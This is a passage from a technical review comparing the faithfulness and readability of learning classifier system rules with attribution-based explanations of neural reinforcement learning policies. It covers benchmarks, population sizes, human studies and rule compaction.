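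Many tests of policies measure the agent's reward after such changes, according to Cheng and colleagues' survey. This can give a different result from measuring its actions. At the first junction in Beechey and colleagues' driving example, removing the sign could change which way the agent turns without changing its return, so the sign would appear unimportant in a test based on reward.

### Predicting an agent's actions: CRAFTER-XAI-Bench

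*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, published in May 2026, introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark that tests explanations by what a reader can predict from them. It uses Crafter, an open-ended game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and meets monsters. The researchers trained three neural policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The policies receive a symbolic description of the game instead of an image, and researchers can edit 104 named features in that description, such as the amount of wood the agent carries.

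Each of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the policy collects wood or when it will sleep. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation offered in reply and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a change to the state and the action the policy should then take. Software makes the change and runs the policy. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over three runs:

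| Explanation | Why | What if | When (counterfactual) | Plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of standard tools | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Language model with tools, claims unchecked | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Language model with tools, claims checked against the policy | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

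The dashboard shows SHAP scores, a summary of important moments in the episode, and counterfactuals, which are altered states in which the policy acts differently. The method in the last row, FAX, splits a language model's draft explanation into claims and tests the uncertain ones by changing the state and running the policy. For example, if one claim is that the policy made a stone pickaxe because of the iron, FAX can remove the iron and check whether the action changes. It drops or rewrites claims that fail.

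The improvement comes from testing the claims rather than from rewriting the text. The researchers had the language model reflect on and revise the same drafts without running the policy. In a separate round of scoring, the drafts scored 0.18 both before and after this revision, while the checked explanations scored 0.40 and beat the revised drafts in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

The dashboard's counterfactuals were correct, because the tool that found them confirmed each one by running the policy. The researchers attribute the dashboard's low score of 0.20 partly to how little usable information it gave. Even accurate numbers can be hard to turn into a prediction, so the score is not the share of the dashboard's contents that were true, and it does not show how accurate the SHAP scores were.

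The comparison also favors FAX in some respects. The benchmark derives the test questions for each explanation from its own claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier questions than one with broader claims. FAX checks its claims with the same kind of edits that the benchmark uses for scoring, and the final explanation can include the results. In a companion test on tabular data, the researchers gave predictions that copied an edit from the explanation only 0.3 of the usual weight, but in Crafter they gave every correct prediction full weight. They also did not compare FAX with a language model that received the same number of policy runs but did not use them to test claims.

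The scores also depend on which language model makes the predictions. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, FAX scored 0.28 and the dashboard 0.17. The researchers did not test whether people could predict the policies better.

A reader may also predict correctly without learning anything from the explanation. The companion test used models that predict diabetes, re-arrest and credit risk, and random explanations would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the explanation tools scored 0.74, the highest of six methods, apparently because it could guess from general knowledge what such models do. When the researchers retrained each model without its most important feature, such as glucose for diabetes, the same language model's score fell (the paper gives both 0.60 and 0.68), while FAX's stayed at about 0.7. Such a test therefore needs policies that behave in ways the reader would not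 expect, which is why the three Crafter policies have different preferences.

### Editing a state is faithful too

The checks in FAX report the policy's own output, so they are faithful by construction, as a rule population is. Systems that aren't rule-based can therefore offer this guarantee too.

For a neural policy, the guarantee covers only the specific edit that was tested. Removing iron from a state shows what the policy does in that state without iron, but not that iron matters in other states or that nothing else would have had the same effect. The edited state may also be impossible in the game, or the edit may change several relevant things at once.

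A single rule can determine the action in far more states than anyone could test by running a network, unless other matching rules change the outcome. If a policy had 104 features with two possible values each, a rule that tested five of them would cover 2⁹⁹ states, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

Attribution scores can help people decide which edits to try. Xiong and colleagues describe computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that attacked twice when experts would have followed the first attack with a special skill. The TabularSHAP scores pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers found a bug that had set this input incorrectly. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the expert sequence. The scores were useful here because the engineers treated them as a lead and confirmed the cause themselves.

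### Giving rules the same test

A program that executed a complete XCS population would get a perfect score on a test of prediction, because it would choose exactly the actions that XCS chooses. A program that executed the network's weights would also get a perfect score, so the test would not show which explanation helps a reader. An informative test has to limit the reader, for example to ten minutes or a fixed number of words.

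The 6-bit multiplexer shows how such a limit could work. Eight rules give the correct answers for its 64 inputs, and each rule covers eight inputs. A reader who sees four of the rules knows 32 answers and has a 50% chance of guessing each of the others, for an expected score of (32 + 16)/64, or 75%. A reader who instead sees the network's answers to four inputs knows only those four and must guess the other 60, for an expected score of (4 + 30)/64, or 53%.

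Attribution scores would do better than this comparison suggests if the test covered a single decision and a reader had to predict the answer for the eight inputs that share the three bits an explanation picks out. With an ideal XCS rule, the reader would get all eight right. With Shapley values, the reader might pick the three bits whose scores push most strongly toward the answer. For 48 of the 64 possible inputs, the three bits picked this way determine the answer.

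The other 16 cases resemble the input 001110, where the answer is 1 and D0, D1 and D2 have the largest scores. A reader would predict 1 whenever those three bits are 1, which is right for seven of the eight such inputs and wrong only for 111110. Over all 64 decisions, 496 of the 512 predictions from Shapley values are correct, or 97%, compared with 100% for the rules.

A test of prediction may therefore barely detect a disagreement between the scores and the rules about which bits matter. The calculation helps the attribution reader somewhat, because they have to be told to pick three bits, while a rule shows how many it tests. It also uses ideal rules that never overlap with rules for a different answer. Both the scores and the rules could do much worse on a harder problem.

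No published study appears to have compared an LCS's rules with attributions for a neural policy in this way. Bishop and colleagues tested only LCSs and explicitly left comparison with other approaches for later. Schönberner and colleagues summarize 63 papers from 2024 to 2026, and none of the summaries describes such a comparison. Claims that LCS rules explain a policy better than attributions do are therefore based on argument rather than a direct test.

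### Whether XCS can learn the same tasks

A comparison also needs tasks that both kinds of policy can learn, and researchers seldom test XCS against other reinforcement learning methods. Schönberner and colleagues describe one extensive exception, in which Steinberger and colleagues used 51 problem instances from five established benchmarks. XCS was competitive on the simpler problems and handled noise well, but it failed completely on two of the five benchmarks. Its rules might describe what it does on those two with perfect faithfulness, but the policy would perform too badly to be worth using.

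The results on other problems are mixed as well. One study in the same survey used a related system to learn speed-control rules for aircraft approaching Tokyo International Airport. In simulations, the rules outperformed a decision tree and reduced total flight time and fuel use. In another study, simple LCSs solved various puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, an AI benchmark, using windows of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells, but failed to scale to larger windows.

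Researchers have applied XCS to a wider range of problems by adding neural networks, but this makes the rules harder to read. Schönberner and two coauthors combined XCSF with a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers. A rule's condition might then require the third number to be between 0.2 and 0.7. Such a condition is exact, but a reader cannot tell what it means in the image. The researchers found that shrinking the image was an effective alternative, which keeps some link between conditions and places on the screen.

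In another experiment, Schönberner and Sven Tomforde switched off the genetic algorithm in XCSF, leaving populations that averaged fewer than 60 randomly created rules. When each rule predicted reward with a linear formula, the system needed the genetic algorithm to perform well enough, but when each rule used a neural network, the random populations matched or exceeded the evolved ones. This suggests that performance depended largely on the networks inside the rules, and a rule's readable condition does not explain what its network computes.

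If a fair comparison uses only tasks that XCS can learn with readable conditions, its results will apply only to such tasks. On harder tasks, a neural policy with imperfect explanations may be the only adequate policy available.

### A fair experiment

The experiment could start with tasks whose inputs have clear names, such as FrozenLake, and include only policies that reach a required level of performance. Crafter's named features would also suit readable rules, but Crafter requires long-term planning, and Bishop and colleagues note that long chains of actions can be difficult for XCS.

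Comparing an XCS and its rules with a network and its attributions would not be enough. If readers predicted the XCS better, the reason might be that it had learned a simpler policy. Researchers can avoid this by giving different readers different explanations of the same policy:

| Policy | Explanation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| XCS | Its own rules | Tests the rules that make the decisions |
| XCS | Attribution scores | Compares scores with rules for one policy |
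| Neural network | Attribution scores | Tests the usual practice |
| Neural network | Rules from an XCS trained to imitate it | Tests rules that do not make the decisions |
| Neural network | Results of edited states | Tests exact answers about single cases |
| Both | Recorded states and actions | Shows what readers learn from examples alone |

The first two rows give the most direct comparison, because only the explanation differs. Shapley values and perturbation methods need only the policy's outputs, so they work on an XCS as well as on a network.

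Every reader should have the same amount of time or text and face the same test states, which the researchers choose before seeing any explanation. Some should be states where the policy acts differently from what an uninformed reader would guess. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* recommends a fixed set of test states as a complement to its own approach. Methods that run the policy to prepare an explanation should all have the same number of runs.

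The readers should include people and language models, since a language model may be able to use a much longer list of rules. Besides predicting actions, the readers could answer questions about causes, such as whether the agent would act differently if it had more wood. Researchers can find the correct answers by running the policy.

With rules, the experiment can also separate errors caused by missing rules from mistakes in reading or applying the rules shown. A program can execute just the rules that the reader saw and guess at random when none matches. In the multiplexer example with four rules, it would score 75% on average. If readers scored 65%, the missing rules would account for 25 percentage points of the shortfall and readers' mistakes for the other 10.

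The same experiment could test attribution methods more strictly. A trained XCS with many overlapping rules is completely known but also complex, unlike the rule lists that Maier and colleagues regard as too trivial for this purpose. For any decision, researchers can compute which inputs affected the match set and the action values, and compare the results with the attribution scores. The comparison would work for SHAP, SARFA and other methods that change the input and observe the output. Gradient methods would be of little use because small changes in an input usually leave the match set unchanged.

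## How large rule populations get, and what people can follow

A rule population explains an LCS faithfully to a person only if that person receives the whole decision procedure. To learn anything from it, the person also has to read the rules and work out what they do together. How hard this is depends on the number and length of the rules.

### Population sizes on 25 datasets

*Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution* reports the population sizes of UCS and two fuzzy relatives, with ten ways of writing rule conditions, on 25 classification datasets. The researchers capped each population at 2,000 rules and made 50 passes through the training data. The average population size over 30 runs ranged from 245 to 1,970 rules.

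β₄-UCS, the system that the paper introduces, ranked first of the ten for small populations when it converted accurate fuzzy conditions into plain intervals. Even so, it averaged more than 1,300 rules on 23 of the 25 datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | Rules in β₄-UCS | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarian section | 80 | 5 | 458 | 62.1% |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 1,328 | 92.0% |
| Soybean | 683 | 35 | 1,871 | 69.5% |
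| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 1,568 | 59.7% |
| Paddy leaf | 6,000 | 3 | 1,353 | 89.0% |
| 20-input multiplexer | 6,000 | 20 | 1,559 | 96.4% |

β₄-UCS had more rules than cases on 17 of the 25 datasets. On the Caesarian section dataset, it had 458 rules for 80 cases. Someone could read all the cases in less time than the rules, although the cases alone would not show how the system classifies a new patient.

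A population can be large for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem, as the multiplexer shows. This version has four address inputs and sixteen data inputs, each a number between 0 and 1 that counts as 1 if it is above 0.5. The construction that gives eight rules for the 6-bit problem gives 32 rules here, which describe the whole function. β₄-UCS held almost fifty times as many rules and still made some mistakes.

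Some of the 1,559 rules had no influence, because β₄-UCS ignores rules with little experience. Most of these populations reached at least two thirds of their maximum allowed size, and a lower cap would have forced them to be smaller, with an unknown loss of accuracy.

Examples in papers can make a rule population seem more readable than it is. The paper illustrates the interpretability of β₄-UCS with the single wine rule about alkalinity of ash and nonflavanoid phenols, which a chemist could assess in a minute. Reading an average wine population once, at ten seconds per rule, would take more than three and a half hours, not counting time to consider how the rules interact.

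According to Heider's *How to Design an LCS to Create Explainable AI Models* (2025), XCS populations usually contain several hundred or even thousands of distinct rules. Schönberner and colleagues surveyed work up to early 2026 and concluded that large populations remain a problem, and that newer systems designed to produce far fewer rules are not yet fully established.

### XCS and the smaller rule sets of PPL-ST

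All 25 datasets are classification problems. For policies, the best evidence on rule-set size comes from Bishop and colleagues' FrozenLake experiment, which compared XCS with their two Pittsburgh systems, PPL-DL and PPL-ST. They used square grids with sides of 4, 8 and 12 cells and tested each with a 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 probability that a move slipped sideways, making twelve environments. The agent could start from any cell except the goal and the holes.

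Bishop and colleagues predicted that PPL-ST would consistently outperform both other systems as the routes became longer and the moves less certain. They measured the average return across all starting cells and compared it with that of an optimal policy. In the grids with slipping, they tested each starting cell 30 times, and they trained every system 30 times.

The systems learn so differently that it is difficult to give them equal training, so Bishop and colleagues gave each one the same number of breeding events in its genetic algorithm. But this gave PPL-ST far more experience of the environment. On the 12 × 12 grid with slipping, PPL-ST kept 672 candidate rule sets and played 3,430 episodes with each in every generation. Over 250 generations, that came to about 576 million episodes, several orders of magnitude more than XCS used.

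PPL-ST performed better than XCS in six environments, including all three with a slip probability of 0.5, and worse in four, including the 12 × 12 grid with slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The difference was not significant in the other two. PPL-ST matched PPL-DL on the smallest grid and beat it on the larger ones. The prediction therefore held for PPL-DL but failed for XCS. PPL-ST was still improving on the largest grid when training ended, so the results there may understate what it can do.

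The difference in size was much clearer. The table gives the range of averages across the four slip probabilities. Best-action rules are those that match in at least one cell and specify the action to which the system assigns the highest value there.

| Grid | Cells where the agent acts | XCS, all rules | XCS, best-action rules | PPL-ST, all rules | PPL-ST, best-action rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
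| 4 × 4 | 11 | 144–203 | 64–108 | 7 | 6.0–6.7 |
| 8 × 8 | 53 | 521–616 | 236–321 | 21 | 17.4–18.4 |
| 12 × 12 | 114 | 1,124–1,459 | 527–790 | 42 | 33.1–35.2 |

On the 8 × 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, XCS averaged 272.2 best-action rules and PPL-ST averaged 18.4. PPL-ST also performed better there.

The agent can act in only 53 cells of the grid, so a table with one row per cell would describe the whole policy. A drawing of the grid with an arrow in each cell would be even easier to follow. XCS used about five times as many best-action rules as the table has rows.

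XCS learns the value of every action, while the arrows show only the best one, so a table of all four action values for each cell is arguably a fairer comparison. That table would have 212 entries, while the full XCS population in this environment averaged 615.7 distinct rules, nearly three times as many. Across all twelve environments, the population had between 2.5 and 4.6 times as many rules as the table had entries. Rules are supposed to summarize many states at once, but these populations were longer than a list of every state with its action values.

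On a task with billions of states, nobody could write out a table covering every state. A population of several thousand rules would be far shorter, but still too long for most people to read.

PPL-ST's 21 rules are fewer than half the number of cells, so they summarize the policy. But Bishop and colleagues fixed the number of rules in advance, at 7, 21 or 42. They found that 21 rules can be enough to outperform XCS on an 8 × 8 grid, but someone using PPL-ST on a new task would have to guess a suitable number or try several, and each attempt takes a lot of computation. On the 12 × 12 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, the user would have to choose between 42 rules and a better-performing population of 1,459.

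### How people perform with rules and other small models

Four experiments tested how well people can use models that researchers usually consider readable. None used LCS rules, and all the models were far smaller than the XCS populations above.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule …*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked 51 business students to solve problems using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules, and rules whose conditions combine several inputs in one formula. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. Larger models generally led to slower and less accurate answers. This supports the suspicion that someone reading a FrozenLake policy would do better with a table of 53 cells than with hundreds of overlapping rules.

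How rules combine also affects how well people understand them. In a study with 47 students, *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared ordered rule lists, like those of PPL-DL, with unordered sets that its method had kept short and largely free of overlap. Students answered questions about the models and described the classes in their own words, both faster and more accurately with the unordered sets. XCS rules are also unordered, but they overlap heavily, so this result does not carry over to them.

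Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the complexity of small unordered rule sets. Online participants had to predict the model's output, check a proposed output, or decide whether a change to the input would change the output. Complexity mainly made people slower and affected their accuracy less. Introducing new concepts that participants had to keep in mind while reading had the largest effect. Abstract inputs, such as the third number in a compressed image, would probably place a similar burden on someone reading an LCS's rules.

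In the largest of the four experiments, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*) asked 1,000 participants to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network, and then the output after a change to the input. Accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic and logical operations rose. For an XCS, the number of operations in one decision depends on how many rules match and how many inputs each of them tests. Finding the matching rules by hand also requires checking every rule in the population.

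These experiments suggest that people could follow an XCS decision when only a few simple rules match. None of them tested models with 600 or 1,500 rules, so they do not show how badly people would do at that size.

### What staff at a plastics manufacturer wanted

Heider and colleagues put their seven questions to staff at REHAU, where they planned to introduce their assistance system for machine operators. REHAU's products include plastic edge bands for furniture. One of the system's tasks was to predict the pressure at which the machine pushes out molten plastic, which depends on eight adjustable settings and many temperature readings.

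The researchers held a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, followed by four main interviews of about 45 minutes each. The interviewees were a process engineer who supervised production, a plant optimization manager from another branch, and the head and one member of the data department. They saw a simple example of an LCS model and one rule with eight inputs, then answered the questions. Their answers differed by role:

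| Role | Total number of rules | Rules that match | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | As many as needed | At most about 4 | Need not be readable if the rule certainly applies |
| Process engineers | At most 15–20 for the pressure task | No separate limit given | No more complex than intervals |
| Data scientists | 30–100 is already highly complex | Matter more than the total | Can be complex if other methods help to analyze them |

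The director had expected only data scientists to want to study the complete model, but the process engineer disagreed. Process engineers want to investigate decisions that went wrong and learn from the model how to improve the production process. The engineer needed a small model for both purposes.

The interviewees said operators would prefer two or three sentences of text, available on request, to graphs or formulas. The head of the data department would accept more rules if they were different from one another.

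These answers are preferences, and nobody tested whether the interviewees could follow 20 rules or would fail with 100. None of the four worked as an operator at the time, although two had earlier in their careers, so their opinions about operators are partly second-hand. A single company also cannot represent every use of an LCS.

A later summary also gave looser limits. Heider cites the journal version of the study, *Assessing model requirements for explainable AI* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2023), for the conclusion that a model should ideally have about 30 rules, up to 100 could be acceptable for most purposes, and fewer than three should match at once. In the earlier account, the data scientists called a range of 30 to 100 rules highly complex.

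In FrozenLake, all of XCS's average populations exceeded even the looser limit of 100 rules, including those for a grid with 11 cells to act in. PPL-ST would meet that limit on all three grids, and the ideal of 30 on the two smaller ones. Heider (2025), in *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, concludes that the major existing LCSs cannot produce the kind of model that REHAU's staff described.

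### Reading only the rules that match

In response to concerns about size, LCS researchers reasonably argue that nobody needs to read the whole population to understand one decision. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution* makes this argument beside its table of population sizes. The match set is much smaller, so users can concentrate on the rules that contributed. The interviews at REHAU support this argument for operators, who mainly want to know why the system suggests a particular setting now.

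Together with the formula, the complete match set explains one XCS decision exactly, but it may be longer than people want. The FrozenLake counts allow a rough estimate of its size. On the 8 × 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, each of the 272.2 best-action rules matches in at least one of the 53 cells where its action is the best, so on average at least 272.2/53, or about 5.1, of these rules match in each cell. If every rule in the full population of 615.7 matches in at least one cell where the agent can act, the average match set has at least 615.7/53, or about 11.6, rules.

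Both figures are minimums. If the average rule matched in three cells, the average match set would have about 35 rules. Even the minimum of 11.6 is well above the four rules that REHAU's process engineer would accept for operators. PPL-ST can have at most 21 matching rules on this grid.

The match set for one state is also poor evidence about other states. Suppose two rules match in a cell. Rule G calls for going right, with a prediction of 0.8 and a fitness of 0.6, and rule D calls for going down, with a prediction of 0.5. The agent goes right. G and D also match in the next cell, so a reader might expect the agent to go right there too. But a third rule, H, matches only in the second cell. It also calls for going right, with a prediction of 0.1 and a fitness of 0.9. The value of going right in the second cell is therefore

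(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.38

and the agent goes down. Everything the reader saw in the first cell was true, but the display gave no hint that H existed.

An engineer could inspect the match set for every cell of a small grid. With 53 cells and at least 11.6 rules per match set, that means reading at least 616 entries, so showing one match set at a time does not shorten the complete policy. On a larger task, the engineer can inspect only a sample of states.

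The head of REHAU's data department similarly suggested that thoroughly validating some rules could justify trusting the others if their performance statistics were similar. This may be sensible engineering, but the confidence then comes from sampling. If an engineer inspects 300 randomly chosen states and finds no bad action, they can be 95% confident that the policy acts badly in fewer than about 1% of states drawn the same way, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Running a neural policy on 300 such states with the same result would justify the same conclusion.

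For each sampled state, the rules also show exactly why the system chose its action. An engineer can then find a bad reason behind a good action, such as a rule that gives the right answer only because two inputs happened to agree, and might look for states in which the same rule causes harm. To rule out such states altogether, someone has to examine the entire rule population, perhaps with a program that searches for conflicts between rules.

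The match set is therefore enough for an operator who wants to check one suggestion and can reject it, but not for a process engineer who wants to understand the model or anyone who must approve a policy before it acts unsupervised. Those last two would also benefit most from a guarantee about the whole policy.

### When a single rule is hard to read

How easily people can follow a rule set also depends on how many inputs each rule covers. A FrozenLake condition has two intervals, one for the column and one for the row, so a reader can picture it as a rectangle on the grid. Bishop and colleagues warn that such conditions scale poorly, because a rule needs one interval for each input. With many inputs, the rules could be hard to understand even if there are few of them.

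A condition on REHAU's eight machine settings would have up to eight intervals, or 16 boundary values. A condition on the 35 inputs in the soybean data could have 70 boundary values. β₄-UCS describes a fuzzy condition with four numbers per input, two for the limits of the range and two for how the degree of match changes within it. A fully fuzzy soybean rule could therefore contain 140 numbers. It may also apply only partly, for example to a degree of 0.3, so the reader could not simply say whether it applied. On average, 77% of the rules that β₄-UCS learned from the soybean data were at least partly fuzzy.

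A rule is shorter when it leaves inputs out. The ideal rules for the 20-input multiplexer test only five inputs each. But an LCS has to learn which inputs it can ignore, and an interval that excludes only a small part of an input's range still adds a condition to the rule.

Such intervals also make rules narrow. If a condition accepts 80% of the range of each input, it covers 64% of the input space with two inputs, 17% with eight, and about 0.04% (0.8³⁵) with 35. Real data do not spread evenly over the input space, so the share of cases covered may be different. Still, rules that test many inputs tend to cover few cases, so the system needs more of them.

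The THEN part of a rule can also grow. In Bishop and colleagues' version of XCS, it contains a linear formula with one weight per input and a constant. With eight inputs and 12 matching rules, a person would have to do 96 multiplications to get the individual predictions, then combine them into action values. Interviewees at REHAU asked for formulas in which only three or four inputs have large weights. This would make the main influences easier to see, but leaving out the small weights would make the calculation inexact.

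A smaller population does not remove this difficulty. PPL-ST used 21 rules on the 8 × 8 grid. If an LCS learned to play Crafter with that few rules, and each rule had an interval for each of Crafter's 104 editable features, the reader would still have to read 2,184 intervals.

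## When the rules shown are not the rules that act

When a population of rules is too large to read, developers usually show people something smaller, such as a reduced set of rules, a chart of the population or a simple model that copies the policy. But the guarantee of faithfulness holds only if the rules people read are the ones that determine the agent's actions. Otherwise, the smaller version is an approximation and can misrepresent the policy, as attribution scores can. Developers can sometimes restore the guarantee by using the smaller version to control the agent, though the agent may then behave differently.

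### Removing rules after training

Compaction removes rules from a trained population while trying to preserve its behavior. Stewart Wilson proposed the first compaction algorithm in 2001. Orhand, Collet and colleagues (2023), in *CRACS*, summarize it in four steps:

1. Rank the rules by a measure such as fitness, numerosity or experience.
2. Starting from the top, add rules to a new set one at a time until the set performs as well as possible on the training data.
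3. Delete the rules that did not improve performance when they were added.
4. Where the remaining rules overlap, keep those that match the most training cases and delete the others.

Phillip Dixon, David Corne and Martin Oates developed a faster algorithm. For each training case in turn, it works out which action XCS would choose and keeps one of the rules that support that action. It favors rules with high numerosity and high predicted reward.

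*A New Compaction Algorithm for LCS Rules* compares Dixon's algorithm with Kharbat, Bull and Odeh's variant of it on a breast cancer dataset. The variant keeps the supporting rule with the best record over the whole dataset, counting wrong classifications against it. XCS produced more than 2,000 rules on average for about 700 cases. Dixon's algorithm left 44 rules with 98.9% accuracy, and the variant left an average of 36.7 with 98.1% accuracy.

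Someone who uses a compacted rule set to explain the original population needs to know its fidelity, or how often the two agree, which these accuracies do not measure. Two rule sets that classify the same tumors as benign or malignant with accuracies of 98.9% and 98.1% may disagree on anywhere from 0.8% to 3% of the cases, depending on how many mistakes they share.

Kharbat and colleagues also object that Dixon's smaller set still needs a computer to weigh the matching rules against each other, in which case the computer might as well store all 2,000. They want rules that doctors can apply directly. This would be more convenient, but a doctor who follows a single matching rule on a printed list is using a different procedure from an XCS that combines all the matching rules.

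### Compaction can change the action

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training cases, so Jordan Bishop and Marcus Gallagher designed an algorithm that goes through states and actions instead. *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning* describes this algorithm, Greedy Niche Mass Compaction (GNMC). For each state-action pair, GNMC ranks the matching rules by a weight, such as their fitness, and keeps rules from the top until they hold a fraction 1 − ρ of the total weight, where the user chooses ρ. A rule stays in the population if GNMC keeps it for at least one pair.

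GNMC generalizes an algorithm that Jie Tan, Jason Moore and Ryan Urbanowicz designed for classification. For each training case, their algorithm considers the rules that classify it correctly and keeps the one with the largest product of accuracy, numerosity and coverage of the input space.

The earlier example with the rules L1, L2 and R1 shows how GNMC can change a decision. The full XCS goes right only because L2, a rule for left with a low prediction, lowers the value of going left. L1 and L2 have fitness values of 0.8 and 0.6, so if ρ is 0.5, GNMC has to keep at least half of their total fitness, which is 0.7. L1 alone has enough. If no other state requires L2, GNMC deletes it, and the agent then goes left. The remaining rules, L1 and R1, are exact copies of rules in the original population, but together they choose a different action than the full XCS does.

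Bishop and Gallagher tested GNMC on the 8 × 8 FrozenLake grid with XCSF, training 30 populations without slipping and 30 with a slip probability of 0.1. They report that GNMC significantly reduced the number of rules. Without slipping, the share of cells in which the agent chose an optimal action did not change. This share measures agreement with an optimal policy, not with the full population's policy. Several actions can be equally good in some cells, so a compacted population could switch between them without changing the share.

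When the agent could slip, only one action was optimal in each cell. Compaction with ρ at 0.99 and fitness as the weight lowered the average share of cells where a population chose that action from 83.2% to 81.2%. The share fell in 19 of the 30 populations, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 5. At least 25 compacted populations therefore chose a different action from the original in one or more cells.

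A few changed actions can matter a great deal. In a further test, the agent started from the top left corner and had 150 episodes in which to reach the goal 100 times. All 30 full populations managed this, but two of the compacted ones did not. Four of the populations show how varied the effects were:

| Population | Optimal actions, before | Optimal actions, after | Average steps to goal, before | Average steps to goal, after |
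|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| 9 | 83% | 81% | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| 24 | 79% | 75% | 32.9 | 15.3 |
| 28 | 79% | 70% | 37.0 | Fewer than 100 successes |

Population 9 lost a net of one optimal action across 53 cells, but its average route became more than twice as long. Bishop and Gallagher found that such cases often come from a few cells at the edge of the grid, where the agent keeps moving into the wall and makes progress only when it slips. Population 24 became faster even though it chose fewer optimal actions.

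An engineer who reads the compacted rules of population 9 while the full population still controls the agent would expect a slow route that the agent does not take. If the compacted rules control the agent instead, they explain its behavior exactly, but the agent does take the slow route. Deploying a compacted set therefore restores the guarantee of faithfulness, but the set is a new policy and needs its own tests.

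### Retraining, and comparing several populations

Developers can also let the rules adapt after compaction. Orhand and colleagues did this with anticipatory LCSs, whose rules predict both the reward for an action and how the action will change the agent's surroundings. Their algorithm, CRACS, deletes a rule if another sufficiently reliable rule for the same action covers all its situations and predicted changes. It also deletes rules for sequences of actions if the system has hardly tested them or if they predict no change.

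In tests on three systems in 23 mazes, where each action had a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one, CRACS removed up to 80% of the rules in one system, 55% in another and 28% in the third. The systems kept all their correct predictions about the mazes, and the number of steps to the exit changed significantly in only 3 of the 69 combinations of system and maze.

However, the agents had 1,000 more attempts at each maze between compaction and the final test, during which they could learn new reward predictions. The results therefore show that the remaining rules can support an equally good policy, but not that compaction left the old policy unchanged. That is enough evidence to deploy the compacted rules, but not to use them to explain the original agent.

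Condensation, the extra training stage that Butz and colleagues used on the multiplexer, shrinks the population itself, so there is no second set of rules. Orhand and colleagues cite a data-mining application by Lanzi in which condensation removed about 94% of the rules with very little effect on performance. However, they consider condensation unsuitable for uncertain environments, where developers cannot easily tell whether the system has learned everything it needs before condensation begins.

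Another approach compares several populations trained on the same problem. Liu (2021), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Understanding Patterns in Data*, observed that accurate rules recur across populations, while useless rules differ. The Razor Cluster Razor algorithm uses this difference to look for what Liu calls the natural solution, the set of all rules that are always correct and that no broader correct rule contains. Compaction often reduces accuracy, and researchers had come to accept this loss in exchange for a smaller rule set. Liu found that natural solutions avoid the loss when the data contain no errors.

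A natural solution can be longer than necessary. For the 6-bit multiplexer, it has 18 rules, although eight are enough to give the correct answers. It includes the redundant rule 0#00## → 0 because no broader correct rule contains it. All 18 rules are true of the multiplexer, so they may help someone understand the problem, but anyone who wants to know how a particular XCS decides still needs the rules that this XCS uses.

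### Charts of a rule population

A chart can summarize thousands of rules on one page. Liu developed three kinds. The first shows which inputs matter in the rules as training progresses, the second shows this separately for each action, and the third shows which values of each input go with each action. Some data-mining LCSs use attribute tracking, which keeps a separate score for each input in each training case. Whenever a case comes up during training, the system finds the rules that classify it correctly and adds each rule's accuracy to that case's scores for the inputs the rule tests.

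Such charts leave out how the inputs combine. For example, all eight multiplexer rules test A1 and A0, and two test each data bit, so a chart of how often the rules test each bit shows 100% for the address bits and 25% for the others. A system with D0 and D3 swapped, so that address 00 selects D3 and address 11 selects D0, would have the same chart but give a different answer on 16 of the 64 inputs.

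Splitting the chart by action does not distinguish the two systems. In both, the four rules for the answer 1 all test both address bits, and each tests a different data bit. Adding the average value that the rules require for each bit does not help either, because in both systems it is 1/2 for each address bit and 1 for each data bit. All 24 ways of assigning the four data bits to the four addresses produce the same charts.

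The chart correctly shows that 25% of the rules in the population test D0. But a chart cannot choose actions, so deploying it would not restore the guarantee of faithfulness, and a reader who infers an action from it may be wrong. The reader can check the inference by looking up the rules behind the chart, such as all the rules that test D0. A neural network usually has no such rules to look up.

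### Trees that copy a neural policy

Developers can also train a readable model to copy a neural policy, a method called distillation. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced a well-known version, VIPER, in 2018. VIPER trains a decision tree on the network's actions and then lets the tree control the agent. It labels the states the tree reaches with the actions the network would have taken, adds them to the training data and trains a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The tree is meant to replace the network, so its branches can faithfully explain the deployed policy.

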